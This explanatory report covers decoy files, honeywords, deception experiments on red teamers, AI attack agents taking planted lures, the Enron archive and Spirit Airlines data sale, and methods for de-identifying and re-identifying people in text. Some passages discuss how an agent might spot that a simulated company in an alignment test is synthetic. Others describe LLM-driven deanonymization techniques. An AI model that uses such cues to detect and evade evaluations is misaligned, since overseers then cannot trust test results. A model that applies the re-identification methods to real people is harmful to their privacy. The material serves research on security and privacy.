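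These properties conflict, because an enticing, believable decoy in a prominent place is also the one its owner is most likely to open by mistake. Bowen and colleagues therefore want the owner to tell decoys from real documents every time, while an attacker does no better than chance. That is possible only if the owner knows something that isn't in the document. If a decoy raises an alarm by contacting a server when someone opens it, a careful attacker could also look for the code that does this.

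Believability may also matter less than the name suggests, because the attacker often has to open a file to judge it, and opening it sets off the alarm.

### Decoys in use

To test their decoys on real intruders, Bowen and colleagues set up machines with three invented users. They filled the home directories with genuine files from other people's accounts, changed the names, and added decoys with names like "stolen passwords" and "credit card". Then they leaked the login details on web forums and chat channels. Twenty people logged in during the first week, and almost all opened decoys among their first few files. Five set off an alarm, for example by trying a Gmail password from a decoy. Some of the others were probably only curious. People opened the "stolen passwords" file even though an ordinary employee would have no obvious reason to keep one.

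Ben Salem's thesis, *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2012), examines intruders who use someone else's account. It describes two user studies first published in *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011). In one, 52 computer science students planted decoys on their own computers for about a week. Four groups of 13 planted 10, 20, 30 or 40 each. Accidental openings by the owners rose faster than the number of decoys. One student, who had never filed a tax return with anyone called Sylvia, named a decoy TaxReturnSylvia.pdf, which the student would recognize as fake but a stranger would not.

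In the other study, people played the intruder without knowing that the computer held decoys, and well-placed decoys exposed all of them within ten minutes. Ben Salem argues that a decoy's believability matters little against a stranger, because opening the file is enough to expose them. An insider may be allowed to read the file, and only stealing or using its contents proves wrongdoing, so a decoy for insiders has to stay convincing after they have read it.

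### Hiding one real password among nineteen fakes

Passwords give a cleaner measure of believability because researchers can estimate how common each one is. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, but a thief who steals the file can often recover them by trying guesses offline. *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposed storing each user's password in a list with k − 1 fakes. A separate computer stores a record of which entry is real and raises an alarm if someone logs in with a fake. If the thief can't tell the fakes from the real password, the first login attempt succeeds with probability 1/k and sets off the alarm with probability (k − 1)/k. With the recommended k of 20, those probabilities are 5% and 95%.

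They warned that this fails if people choose passwords in a recognisable way. One of their methods replaces the last few characters at random, which could produce the list "57\*flavors, 57\*flavrbn, 57\*flavctz". An attacker could easily pick out the first as the real password because it ends in an ordinary word.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Analysis of Honeywords*, tested four of the proposed methods on ten leaked collections containing 104 million passwords. A simple attack, which ranks the 20 entries by how common they are in leaked data, found the real password on the first guess 29.29% to 32.62% of the time, depending on the method. Better statistical models of passwords raised this to 34.21% to 49.02%. An attacker who also knew details such as the user's name and birthday succeeded 56.81% to 67.98% of the time.

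The fakes failed because random replacement rarely produces the passwords people choose. In data from a Chinese shopping site, "123456" was the real password for 1.44% of accounts, but replacing the last characters produced it as a fake for only 0.0057%, so when it appears in a list, it is real about 99.6% of the time.

The general rule is simple if the fakes are independent of the real password. Let P(x) be the probability that a person chooses x, and Q(x) the probability that the generator produces it. The chance that entry i is the real one is

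[P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] ÷ Σⱼ [P(xⱼ)/Q(xⱼ)],

where the sum runs over the whole list. If P and Q are identical, every ratio is 1 and the answer is 1/k. But suppose the real password is ten times as likely to come from a person as from the generator, while the ratio for each of the 19 fakes is 1. The thief's chance is then 10/29, or about 34%.

Fakes modeled on real examples are harder to tell from the real thing, but an attacker can still sometimes do it. Wang and colleagues also generated fake passwords with two statistical models trained on leaked passwords, and attacked them with this ratio. The first guess at the real password was right 17.61% of the time for one model and 26.24% for the other.

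Averages also understate the damage, because a thief can start with the easiest accounts. With 10,000 wrong guesses allowed across 8.1 million accounts, a thief would find about 526 passwords if the fakes were perfect. The attack found at least 710,930 against each of the four methods. Later generators have trouble with a thief who knows the same people's passwords at other sites. In *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, Huang, Bauer and Reiter find that existing methods can't keep both false alarms and missed break-ins near their ideal rates against such a thief when people choose their own passwords.

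Juels and Rivest did have methods that reach exactly 1/k, but these change how people get their passwords. In one, users no longer choose their own. Instead, the system generates 20 candidates and picks one at random to be the real password. It doesn't matter how odd the candidates look, because nothing about the real one sets it apart.

### Telling attackers about the decoys

Intruders who know about decoys might avoid them. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes an experiment on this question with over 130 professional red teamers, who attack computer systems to test them. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results for 123 of them.

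Each participant spent a day attacking an identical simulated network of 50 real machines. For about half the participants, the network also had 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines would but resisted every attack. Some participants in each group were warned that there might be deception. The last column of the table counts attempts to use EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows, against real machines.

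| Group | Participants | Successful attacks reported, average | EternalBlue alerts, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

The decoys worked even though participants knew they might be there, and on several measures the warning made them more effective. Every participant who faced decoys triggered a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and that person also took several real machines for fakes: "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." (A honeypot is a decoy computer.)

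The warning alone had no statistically significant effect, although some people blamed their failures on decoys that did not exist. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the simulated network was too tidy. It lacked the mistakes, careless users and mismatched policies of a real network, so suspicious attackers had little to mistake for a trap.

The decoys were basic, and a day is much shorter than most professional engagements. The participants also risked nothing by being caught, so real criminals might have been more careful.

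### When a language model writes the bait or takes it

Language models can now tailor decoys to a particular organisation. *PHANTOM* (2026) generates eight kinds of fake credential this way and scores their believability. Semantic coherence, roughly whether the content makes sense together, had the largest effect on quality, at 4.52 standard deviations. That is a very large effect on the quality of the decoys, but the number of intruders caught could depend more on where the decoys are placed. *SoK* (2025), a review of honeypots that use language models, treats believability and fidelity as separate measures, presumably because a rough imitation can still convince someone in a hurry. It also criticises the available data for coming mostly from unsophisticated attacks.

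The intruder can also be an AI agent. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), an attack agent called ARTEX met planted lures in 110 valid runs. The researchers' software extracted a planted fake in 55 of them. In 18 of those 55, the fake appeared only in raw tool output and ARTEX never recorded it. ARTEX recorded the fake but questioned it in 7, and reported it as genuine in the other 30.

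ARTEX came to suspect planted data by checking it for consistency. In one run it found an administrator password, tried to log in, failed, and concluded that the password was a decoy. It then reported that a secret key from the same file was genuine. ARTEX called something a decoy or trap in 10 runs, but in 5 of them it still reported another planted value as real. A person who found one fake in a file would probably distrust the rest of it.

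Decoys may work less well when the agent can also reach a real weakness. *Optional Traps* (2026) studies that case and compares decoys with ordinary security measures alone. Without such a comparison, a high rate of agents attacking decoys doesn't show that the decoys protected anything.

### What carries over to a simulated company

There seems to be no published test of these ideas on the records of an agent environment, so everything from here on is inference.

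Decoys and simulated workplace records differ most in their purpose. A decoy should attract attention, and often it has to convince its reader only until the file is open. Most emails in a simulated company should attract no attention, and an agent may read hundreds of them in one session. Background records therefore shouldn't be enticing or conspicuous. Only the planted temptation in an alignment test resembles a decoy, and even that should be less obvious than a file called "stolen passwords".

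Variability is the property of decoys that applies best to synthetic workplace data. Bowen and colleagues wanted decoys to vary because an intruder who learns to recognise some of them will use that knowledge to spot the rest. An agent can do the same with repeated names or openings. The requirement is harder to meet for a corpus, since small differences from real text add up over many records. The records must also refer to one another correctly, which a decoy tax form rarely has to do.

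The honeyword results are another reason to check what a generator almost never writes. A real password of "123456" was easy to spot because the fakes so rarely included it. The workplace equivalent might be a one-word reply or an email sent to the wrong person. But the success rates don't carry over to agents, because the thief knows that exactly one entry in the list is real, while an agent has no such guarantee and has to decide whether the whole company is fake.

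The method of choosing the real password at random from a generated list could also help designers plant a temptation. They could generate 20 workplace disputes by the same process and build the test around one picked at random, instead of writing 500 dull threads and then carefully composing one about fraud. The chosen thread would then have no distinctive style. This wouldn't hide that all 20 are synthetic, and the process would have to produce disputes serious enough to test anything.

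Bowen and colleagues also had the advantage of placing their decoys among genuine files, which a fully synthetic company doesn't have. Adding a few real but irrelevant documents might make invented ones somewhat more credible, but the contrast could equally make the invented ones stand out.

The Tularosa results need the most care, because a defender benefits when an intruder wastes a day worrying about decoys, but the same suspicion in an agent is a problem for the test designer. The point about tidiness seems useful for both. In an office full of ordinary mistakes, an agent that notices a wrong date can explain it as another mistake.

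## Where do real workplace records come from?

Companies rarely let outsiders read their email, so for about twenty years most research on workplace messages relied on the archive of one bankrupt energy company, Enron. AI developers have only recently started paying for other archives.

### Enron and Avocado

Enron collapsed in December 2001 after an accounting fraud. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) was investigating whether the company had manipulated electricity prices in the western states, and in 2003 it published employees' emails online. A researcher at MIT bought a copy, and others repaired it and distributed it for free. The version on Carnegie Mellon University's website has about 500,000 messages from some 150 people, mostly senior managers.

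Enron's employees did not write their emails for the public, and some contained Social Security numbers, credit card numbers or details of family problems. Carnegie Mellon's version leaves out some messages because former employees asked for them to be removed. In 2013 the software company Nuix removed more than 10,000 items containing personal information from the Enron data and released the result. By then, people had been copying the original for ten years, and nobody could withdraw those copies.

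The Enron archive's age is one of several problems with using it to fill a simulated company. Carnegie Mellon's version has no attachments. Enron had about 20,000 employees, so the archive's 150 mailboxes show only one side of many conversations, and the emails from the last months are about a collapse that few companies go through. The archive is also probably in models' training data, because The Pile, a large public collection of training text from 2020, includes it.

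The Avocado collection, which the Linguistic Data Consortium released in 2015, is better in some of these respects. It contains emails, attachments, calendars and contacts from 279 accounts at a failed IT company. Researchers have to sign an agreement to use it. This gives the former staff some protection and probably keeps most of the text out of training data, but it also prevents anyone from publishing a benchmark that includes the emails.

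### Borrowing Enron's themes

A benchmark can also take its topics from a real archive without taking the text. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), an email test from Microsoft, contains 65 new messages generated from recurring business themes in the Enron emails. It also includes 15 calendar events, 15 contacts and 10 to-do items that are linked to the mailbox. For example, the sender of an email also appears in the contacts and on a meeting's guest list. The researchers chose topics for the tasks partly from aggregate counts of what people had asked a prototype assistant to do.

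The best of the eight model configurations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of the 206 tasks, although 99.7% of its tool calls worked. It passed 37.7% of the tasks that involved one kind of data, such as messages, and 16.7% of those that involved three. The gap suggests that agents have trouble with work that spans several kinds of data, though the two groups of tasks also differ in other ways.

This method avoids publishing anyone's private email, but it doesn't hide where the material came from. The mailbox belongs to "Vince Kaminski", the name of Enron's real head of research. One task has the agent file messages in folders called Raptor, Dynegy and FERC, after some of Enron's off-the-books partnerships, a company that nearly bought it, and its regulator. A model trained on accounts of the scandal would identify the source at once. That matters little when testing whether an agent can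 file email, but it would be a serious flaw in an alignment test.

### The market for dead companies' archives

SimpleClosure, a company that helps start-ups shut down, now also helps them sell their old records. Buyers include Mercor and Surge AI, which supply training data to AI developers. Founders of failed companies get money for files that would otherwise probably be deleted.

Buyers mainly want the connections between records. The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* describes a chain from a support ticket to the emails about it, the code change that followed, the review and the effect on the business. Text from the public web rarely contains such a chain, and the generators described in earlier sections need an event log and many checks to imitate one.

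The argument is reasonable, but there is little public evidence for it. MIT Technology Review noted in October 2026 that no company had released tests comparing real data with the alternatives. The payments show that buyers expect archives to be useful. Buyers may have private results that support this, but outsiders can't tell how much the archives improve an agent.

Most sales are private, so prices rarely become public. The main exception is the sale of Spirit Airlines' records, because a bankruptcy court had to approve it.

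### What Google bought from Spirit

Spirit, a low-cost American airline, filed for bankruptcy for the second time in August 2025 and stopped flying on 2 May 2026, putting about 17,000 people out of work. On 14 August, it auctioned its internal data. Google opened the bidding at $5 million and won at $10 million, with Mercor as the backup buyer at $7.5 million.

During the auction, Mercor also offered $7 million to take the raw data and remove the identifying details itself. The Next Web points out that this was more than Mercor's previous bid of $5.2 million for de-identified data. But Mercor eventually bid $7.5 million for the de-identified version, so the $7 million offer may just reflect competition with Google rather than a higher value for raw records.

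PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, published the most detailed public account of the court filing. The schedule attached to the sale agreement divided the airline's records as follows.

| Kind of record | Included, after de-identification | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts; 500 million Microsoft Teams records | 15.8 million customer chats; 30.9 million call recordings |
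| Files and software | 37.7 million stored files and other items; 667,563 IT tickets; 516 code repositories with 372,585 commits | Website analytics |
| Passengers | 190 million booking records; 7.5 billion transactions | 97.5 million customer profiles; 50.2 million loyalty-scheme members |
| Staff | 175,658 employee records; 3.4 million payroll records; 148,018 tax forms; 1.1 million time-card entries | Nothing |
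| Complaints | Lawsuit files | 2.5 million disability requests; about 346,000 complaints to the Department of Transportation |

The schedule settles some of the disagreement between news reports. *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* (Broderick, 2026) lists frequent-flyer information among the records in the deal, but the schedule leaves it out. *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Axios, 2026) reports that the data contains no personally identifiable information. This describes the data as Google is supposed to receive it. An airline's booking records normally contain passengers' names, which someone would have to remove before the transfer.

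The parties changed the terms in November, and it is unclear from published accounts whether the booking records are still included. The widely quoted figures of 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages are round numbers from the August schedule. Google will probably receive fewer emails and messages than that, because the new terms exclude more material.

If Google were buying only the messages, it would be paying about 1.7 cents for each. PPC Land considers $10 million low for a working airline's complete internal records, and compares it with the roughly $60 million a year that Google reportedly pays for Reddit's data. One commentator on X guessed that the records were worth three to five times the price. But Spirit was bankrupt and had few bidders, and Google also has to pay for the de-identification, so neither comparison is much of a guide to what a healthy company could charge.

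### Who removes the names

Under the August agreement, Spirit would first send the files to an outside contractor, which would remove or transform identifying details before Google received anything. Google could choose the contractor and comment on the process, and would pay for the work. The Next Web calls this standard commercial drafting but notes that it doesn't sound much like an independent audit, which seems fair.

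The contractor also had to preserve "referential integrity", meaning the links between records. If an employee becomes Person 4,182 in an email, the same person should be Person 4,182 in the IT ticket and the payroll file. Buyers want these links, but the links also make it easier to identify Person 4,182.

This takes a lot of work. For example, replacing authors' names in a Git repository changes the commit identifiers, so the contractor would also have to update every ticket and chat message that quotes an old one.

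### The union's objection

The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, which represents Spirit's former cabin crew, objected to the agreement days after The Next Web remarked in August that a bankrupt company's estate has nobody left to object. According to SiliconANGLE, the union argued that the agreement relied on consumer protections even though the most confidential material concerned employees. Judge Sean Lane postponed the hearing to consider the objection.

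The table supports the union's point. Spirit held back its customer profiles, calls and complaints, but none of its main categories of staff records. In *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) add that the agreement didn't mention employees' privacy. Both are lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which filed a brief supporting the union.

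Consent and money were also at issue. CWA (2026), the parent union, quotes the flight attendants' president, Sara Nelson: "Our data simply is not for sale." She said members were still waiting for pay they were owed, including for unused holiday and sick leave. In their view, the airline was selling their correspondence while it still owed them money.

Spirit and Google had reasonable arguments too. A bankrupt company is supposed to raise as much as it can for its creditors, and these records had few other uses once Spirit stopped flying. Google told Fortune (2026) that it would not receive any personal information. It later added that an independent third party would de-identify any personal information that Spirit did not exclude.

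Critics doubted that this would be enough. The privacy lawyer Alan Chapell, quoted by PPC Land, pointed out that Google was arguing in competition cases that search data is nearly impossible to anonymise. Google's positions don't strictly contradict each other, since they concern different kinds of data, but email about named colleagues doesn't seem much easier to anonymise than search queries.

In October, 121 federal lawmakers joined in, arguing in a letter that removing names may not protect workers, because AI systems can combine details from several sources (Members of Congress, 2026). A small group of crew members could be identifiable from their base, schedule and a few messages. The lawmakers wanted the companies to leave out at least training records, time cards, payroll data, and any emails or files containing information about flight attendants. For the remaining data, they asked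 for a de-identification process that the workers had agreed to, an independent review, limits on later use, and a ban on profiling groups of workers.

They also wanted to exclude voluntary safety reports, in which pilots and other staff describe mistakes and hazards. Airlines depend on these reports to prevent accidents, and staff may stop filing them if they think the reports could end up with another company.

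The same month, a court-appointed privacy ombudsman recommended approving the sale. But EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026) reports that her review covered only consumers and did not assess the risks to employees.

### The revised deal

On 9 November the union withdrew its objection in exchange for new terms. Google agreed to exclude employees' health and medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identification documents (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

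The new terms also add an independent assessor. *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the parties will choose the assessor in consultation with the unions. The contractor must estimate the risk that someone could identify passengers or employees from the processed records. According to Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*, the assessor must examine that estimate before the contractor can certify the data. This partly answers the complaint that Google was choosing, paying and supervising the contractor.

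Google must also keep the data confidential and process it in a secure environment. It must not try to identify the people in the data or profile employees.

Judge Lane approved the sale on 17 November, finding that the procedures for de-identifying and preparing the data complied with data protection law. The union had made its withdrawal conditional on a written order that closely matched the agreed terms. EconoTimes reported the next day that the court had not yet entered the order and that nobody had confirmed the transfer.

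The union called the outcome a historic win. It got much more than the August agreement offered, but not everything the lawmakers had asked for. Payroll data and time cards don't appear among the excluded records in reports of the new terms, and employees' emails and chats are still the main part of the sale.

What happens to the data later is less certain. The August agreement let Google share the data with other companies if they accepted the same duty not to identify people. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a consumer privacy company, told Smalley that someone always finds a way to connect the details when such data is copied, licensed or stolen. "Always" is too strong, but the agreement would not bind someone who stole the data.

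These protections also make the archive less complete. An agent may find employees discussing an angry passenger but not the complaint itself, or a manager's reply to an employee whose disciplinary record is missing. Language models tend to make simulated employees too agreeable, so the excluded records would have been among the most useful for testing how agents handle conflict. I still expect the remaining emails to contain far more everyday disagreement than a generated corpus, if they are readable after de-identification.

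### Collecting records from people who still have jobs

Developers can also get records from people who are still working. Meta tried to collect such records from its own staff, but The Next Web reports that the company paused the programme after employees revolted.

WIRED reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had asked contractors to upload actual work files from their past jobs so that it could compare AI agents with people on the same tasks. OpenAI told the contractors to remove confidential and personal details themselves.

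This gives workers more control than Spirit's employees had, since they choose what to upload and are paid for taking part. But the files often belong to a former employer who has not agreed to share them. Lawyers warned that contractors could break confidentiality agreements or reveal trade secrets even after removing names, and that OpenAI was taking a considerable risk by relying on contractors to judge what was confidential. For example, a consultant might delete the client's name from a spreadsheet but leave in the profit margins the client most wanted to hide.

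Uploaded files are also better suited to testing single tasks than to populating a simulated company. The consultant's spreadsheet shows the finished work, but someone would have to invent the emails in which the client changed the question twice and the earlier version that a colleague rejected.

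## Can real emails and documents be made anonymous?

A company can remove most names from its email fairly easily. Keeping readers from identifying the people is much harder, because their colleagues, jobs, dates and writing habits also reveal who they are, and buyers of an archive want to keep many of those details.

### One email, step by step

Suppose the team with the faulty billing page were real, and its archive contained this email:

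> From: Priya Raman
> To: Tom Hale
> Tuesday 14 May 2024, 16:52
>
> tom, omar's at the tribunal again thursday so he cant test the tax fix. can lena do it?? and well done for winning the tandem race on sunday!! pri

A de-identification program first looks for direct identifiers, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. Email addresses and phone numbers follow fixed patterns. To find names, most tools use named-entity recognition, in which a model marks words that refer to people, places and organisations. The names in the header are easy to find, but the program could miss "omar's" and "pri". Identifiers also turn up in scanned images, tracked changes and file metadata, as the de-identification company Tonic.ai points out on its sales page, *Anonymized company data for reinforcement learning environments*.

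The program then links all mentions of the same person. "Pri", "Priya Raman", her chat handle and the name on her Git commits should all lead to one record. If the program splits her into two people, one will seem to answer emails that were sent to the other. If it merges two employees named Tom, the data will show one person doing both jobs.

Next, the program replaces each person's name everywhere. Priya Raman becomes Kavita Shah in the mail, chat, calendar and file names, and her email address changes to match. Blanking out the names would reveal less but also damage the records. If "Dana Reyes approved the renewal", an example from Tonic.ai, becomes "[NAME] approved the renewal", an agent can't work out from it who gave the approval. The company also has to destroy or lock away the list that matches real names to replacements, because anyone who has it can reverse the process.

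To disguise the dates, the program can shift them all by the same secret number of days, preferably a multiple of seven so that weekdays don't change. If it moves everything back 13 weeks, Priya's email is dated Tuesday 13 February, but Christmas greetings arrive in September. One email about an election result could also reveal the shift for the whole archive. A different shift for each employee would limit that damage, but some replies would then be dated before the messages they answer.

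After these steps, the email reads:

> From: Kavita Shah
> To: Ben Frost
> Tuesday 13 February 2024, 16:52
>
> ben, yusuf's at the tribunal again thursday so he cant test the tax fix. can nora do it?? and well done for winning the tandem race on sunday!! kav

Tom is still easy to find, because the race results are probably online under the winners' real names and his LinkedIn page may name his employer. The race is an indirect identifier, a detail that can identify someone when combined with other information. Omar's tribunal is another, and so is his job if the company has only one tester. Priya's missing apostrophes and double question marks could identify her to anyone who has other emails from her.

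A careful editor could remove all of these clues:

> Ben, Yusuf is unavailable on Thursday, so he can't test the tax fix. Could Nora do it? Congratulations on Sunday. Kavita

This version is much safer, but it no longer explains why Yusuf keeps missing work. It also sounds as if a language model wrote it, so the company would be selling real email that seems synthetic.

### What a 99% catch rate leaves behind

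The usual measure of a de-identification tool is recall, the share of identifying mentions it catches. Suppose an archive has 100 million emails with five such mentions each. A tool with 99% recall would miss five million of the 500 million mentions. If the archive has 80,000 accounts, as Spirit's does, that is about 62 missed mentions per account.

If the tool has an independent 1% chance of missing each mention of a person, its chance of catching all n mentions is 0.99ⁿ. That is 90% for someone with 10 mentions, 37% for someone with 100, and about 1 in 23,000 for someone with 1,000.

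The misses probably cluster around particular names. A tool might catch every mention of Michael Smith but keep missing a colleague called Joy Field, because both parts of her name are ordinary words. Its recall for her name could be close to zero while its average recall stayed at 99%. Each miss is more serious if the tool replaces a person's name with the same stand-in throughout, because a single email that contains both her real name and her stand-in identifies her in the whole archive.

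Recall also gives every detail the same weight. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool can score well by removing details that reveal little, such as gender, while missing a date of birth. The paper cites an estimate that postcode, date of birth and gender together uniquely identify 87% of Americans.

### Finding people without their names

An attacker can sometimes identify people just from who knows whom. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, had a network of 224,000 Twitter users without names and a network of 3.3 million Flickr users with names. They started with 150 people whose accounts they had already matched, called seeds. For each other Flickr user, the program looked for Twitter users connected to the same matched people. Roughly, it calculated

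score = matched contacts in common ÷ √(the candidate's number of contacts).

The program accepted the best candidate only if it stood out from the second best, and only if the same search in the opposite direction led back to the original person. Each new match helped it find others. Narayanan and Shmatikov checked the results on about 27,000 people who seemed to use both sites. With well-connected people given more weight, the program identified 30.8% correctly and 12.1% incorrectly, and left the rest unmatched. It did this even though less than 15% of these people's relationships appeared on both sites.

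For a company archive, the second network could be LinkedIn connections or a former employee's mailbox. Seeds would be easy to get, since anyone who worked there could probably recognise a few dozen colleagues. But an office is much smaller than Twitter, and the method stops working with too few seeds, so the 30.8% figure doesn't apply here.

The text itself can also reveal personal traits. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, had nine language models guess traits such as age, location and income from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and the model infers that they live in Melbourne. Even after a commercial anonymiser had removed every place name it detected, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

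A model can identify someone by combining many guesses that wouldn't identify them individually, such as that they live in Melbourne. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They first removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. One model summarised what each account revealed about its owner, an embedding search narrowed about 89,000 accounts to the 100 most similar, and stronger models picked one or none. When set so that 99% of its answers were right, the attack found 45.1% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an older method based on fixed attributes.

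In a separate experiment, an agent with web search identified 67% of 338 Hacker News users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. Everyone in these experiments had openly linked the two accounts, so they were probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous.

People are easier to identify when they have written more. Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users across two sets of posts by the films they discussed. They found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. Thousands of emails reveal far more about an employee than a discussion of ten films would.

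*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006, which are closer to a messy work archive. The researchers chose 40 histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, and left out those that gave the user's name. A web-searching agent then tried to identify the users, and the researchers could confirm 10 of the names it gave from public evidence.

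Writing style identifies people too. *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations* (2026) tested this on Enron emails with the headers removed. A classifier choosing between seven senders scored 82.5%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. After a model rewrote the emails, a different classifier's score fell from 69.1% to 20.3%. Rewriting therefore works well against this kind of attack, but it removes the variety in people's writing that makes real email valuable.

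Most of these studies chose people or texts that were likely to be identifiable, and the rate can be much lower without that selection. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published about people's use of AI and confirmed 43 matches, or 3.4%. Earlier, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) had identified 6 of 24 scientists in the same collection, and Lermen and colleagues had identified 9 of 33. Lermen and colleagues also cite research in which the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

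None of these experiments involved an attack on a de-identified company archive. Such an archive could be easier to attack than an interview because it contains years of text about each person. If the attacker knows which company it came from, the candidates are also limited to people who worked there.

### Testing the tools

*The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) made it possible to test anonymization tools on more than names. It contains 1,268 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Annotators marked the personal information in each case, noted whether it identifies someone directly or indirectly, and linked mentions of the same person. The benchmark measures how well a tool protects people's privacy and how much useful text it leaves.

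However, the court cases are public, so a model may have been trained on the originals. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) warns that this could make attacks look more successful than they would be on private documents. Court judgments are also written much more carefully than office chat.

RAT-Bench avoids the first problem by using invented texts of medical appointments, meetings and chatbot conversations. The people in them have realistic combinations of traits from US census data, so Krčo and colleagues can estimate how many Americans share the traits an attacker infers. A person counts as identified if the attacker recovers a direct identifier, or if the other details give it more than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person.

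The table shows how often that happened. Unusual forms include slang and oddly formatted phone numbers.

| Tool | Details in standard form | Details in unusual form | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio (Microsoft's free tool) | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure (Microsoft's commercial tool) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
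| Repeated rewriting, told all 15 kinds of detail to hide | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Repeated rewriting, told 5 of the 15 | 44% | 64% | 22% |

Azure did well partly because it deleted a lot of harmless text. Repeated rewriting, in which one model attacks the text and another revises it, worked best when the models were given the exact details to hide. In a company archive, nobody could list all of those details in advance, and a list would probably leave out something like a tandem race.

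These percentages are more useful for comparing tools than for predicting how many employees someone could find in a real archive, because Krčo and colleagues chose combinations of traits that made people easy to identify. The comparison can change with the language. In a smaller test with standard details, Presidio's figure was 48% in English but 88% in Spanish.

### Using a model as the anonymiser

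*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes AURA, a system that first attacks a text to find out what needs hiding. A web-searching model looks for details that could identify the speaker. Other models then mask the risky passages and write several replacements. One model tries to infer the hidden details from each version, while another estimates how much useful information it has lost. AURA chooses the safest version and uses the estimate of lost information only to break ties.

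The researchers tested the anonymization method on 53 of Anthropic's published interviews, each of which an earlier attack had linked to a person or small group. Three web-searching models then tried to identify the people again. To measure usefulness, the researchers paired facts about each person with facts about what they said, and had a model check how many pairs it could still recover.

| Method | Identified out of 53, lowest and highest attacker | Information kept |
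|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a model, short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier repeated-rewriting method | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with a list of risks for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Random word replacement, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59.3% |

AURA is clearly better than the earlier rewriting method here, but it still loses about a quarter of the information. It also handles only one interview at a time. In an archive, it would have to make the same change in every related email, ticket and calendar entry. If it changes Omar's tribunal to a dental appointment in one email but his calendar still lists the tribunal, the records contradict each other and Omar's privacy is not protected.

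Replacing true details with false ones also leaves some people identifiable. Wen and Li tested this on synthetic interviews based on 822 real people who had described themselves on Reddit. On 143 interviews where at least one attacker had identified the person, the average success rate was 75.1%. Masking names with Presidio reduced it to 62.0%, and plausible false details reduced it to 34.2%. Some models noticed contradictions between the true and false details but dismissed them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

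Wen and Li also tried instructing the attacking models to respect privacy. This reduced the success rate to 21.6%, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. The instruction also offers no protection against someone who runs their own model without it.

### Differentially private text

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a company releases, whatever else an attacker knows. The company can train a model on its emails, add calibrated noise during training, and release only new text that the model generates, rather than edited versions of the emails.

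Let M be this whole process. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two archives D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Noisy training usually satisfies a slightly weaker version, which adds a tiny number δ to the right-hand side. A smaller ε gives more protection. With ε = 1, including Priya's email can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which is a very weak guarantee.

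The definition depends on what counts as one record. If a record is a single email, the guarantee for someone who wrote k emails weakens to a factor of e^(kε). With ε = 1 and 5,000 emails, that factor is e⁵⁰⁰⁰, which provides no protection. To protect Priya as a person, the two archives have to differ in everything she wrote. The company then has to add more noise, limit how many of each person's emails it uses, or both.

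Even that doesn't protect Omar, because his tribunal appears in Priya's email. The company would have to find every message about him, including the one that calls him "omar" in lower case, and treat them all as part of his record. The guarantee also does little to protect secrets that many people discuss. If 500 employees write about a planned merger, the model can learn about it without relying much on any one of them.

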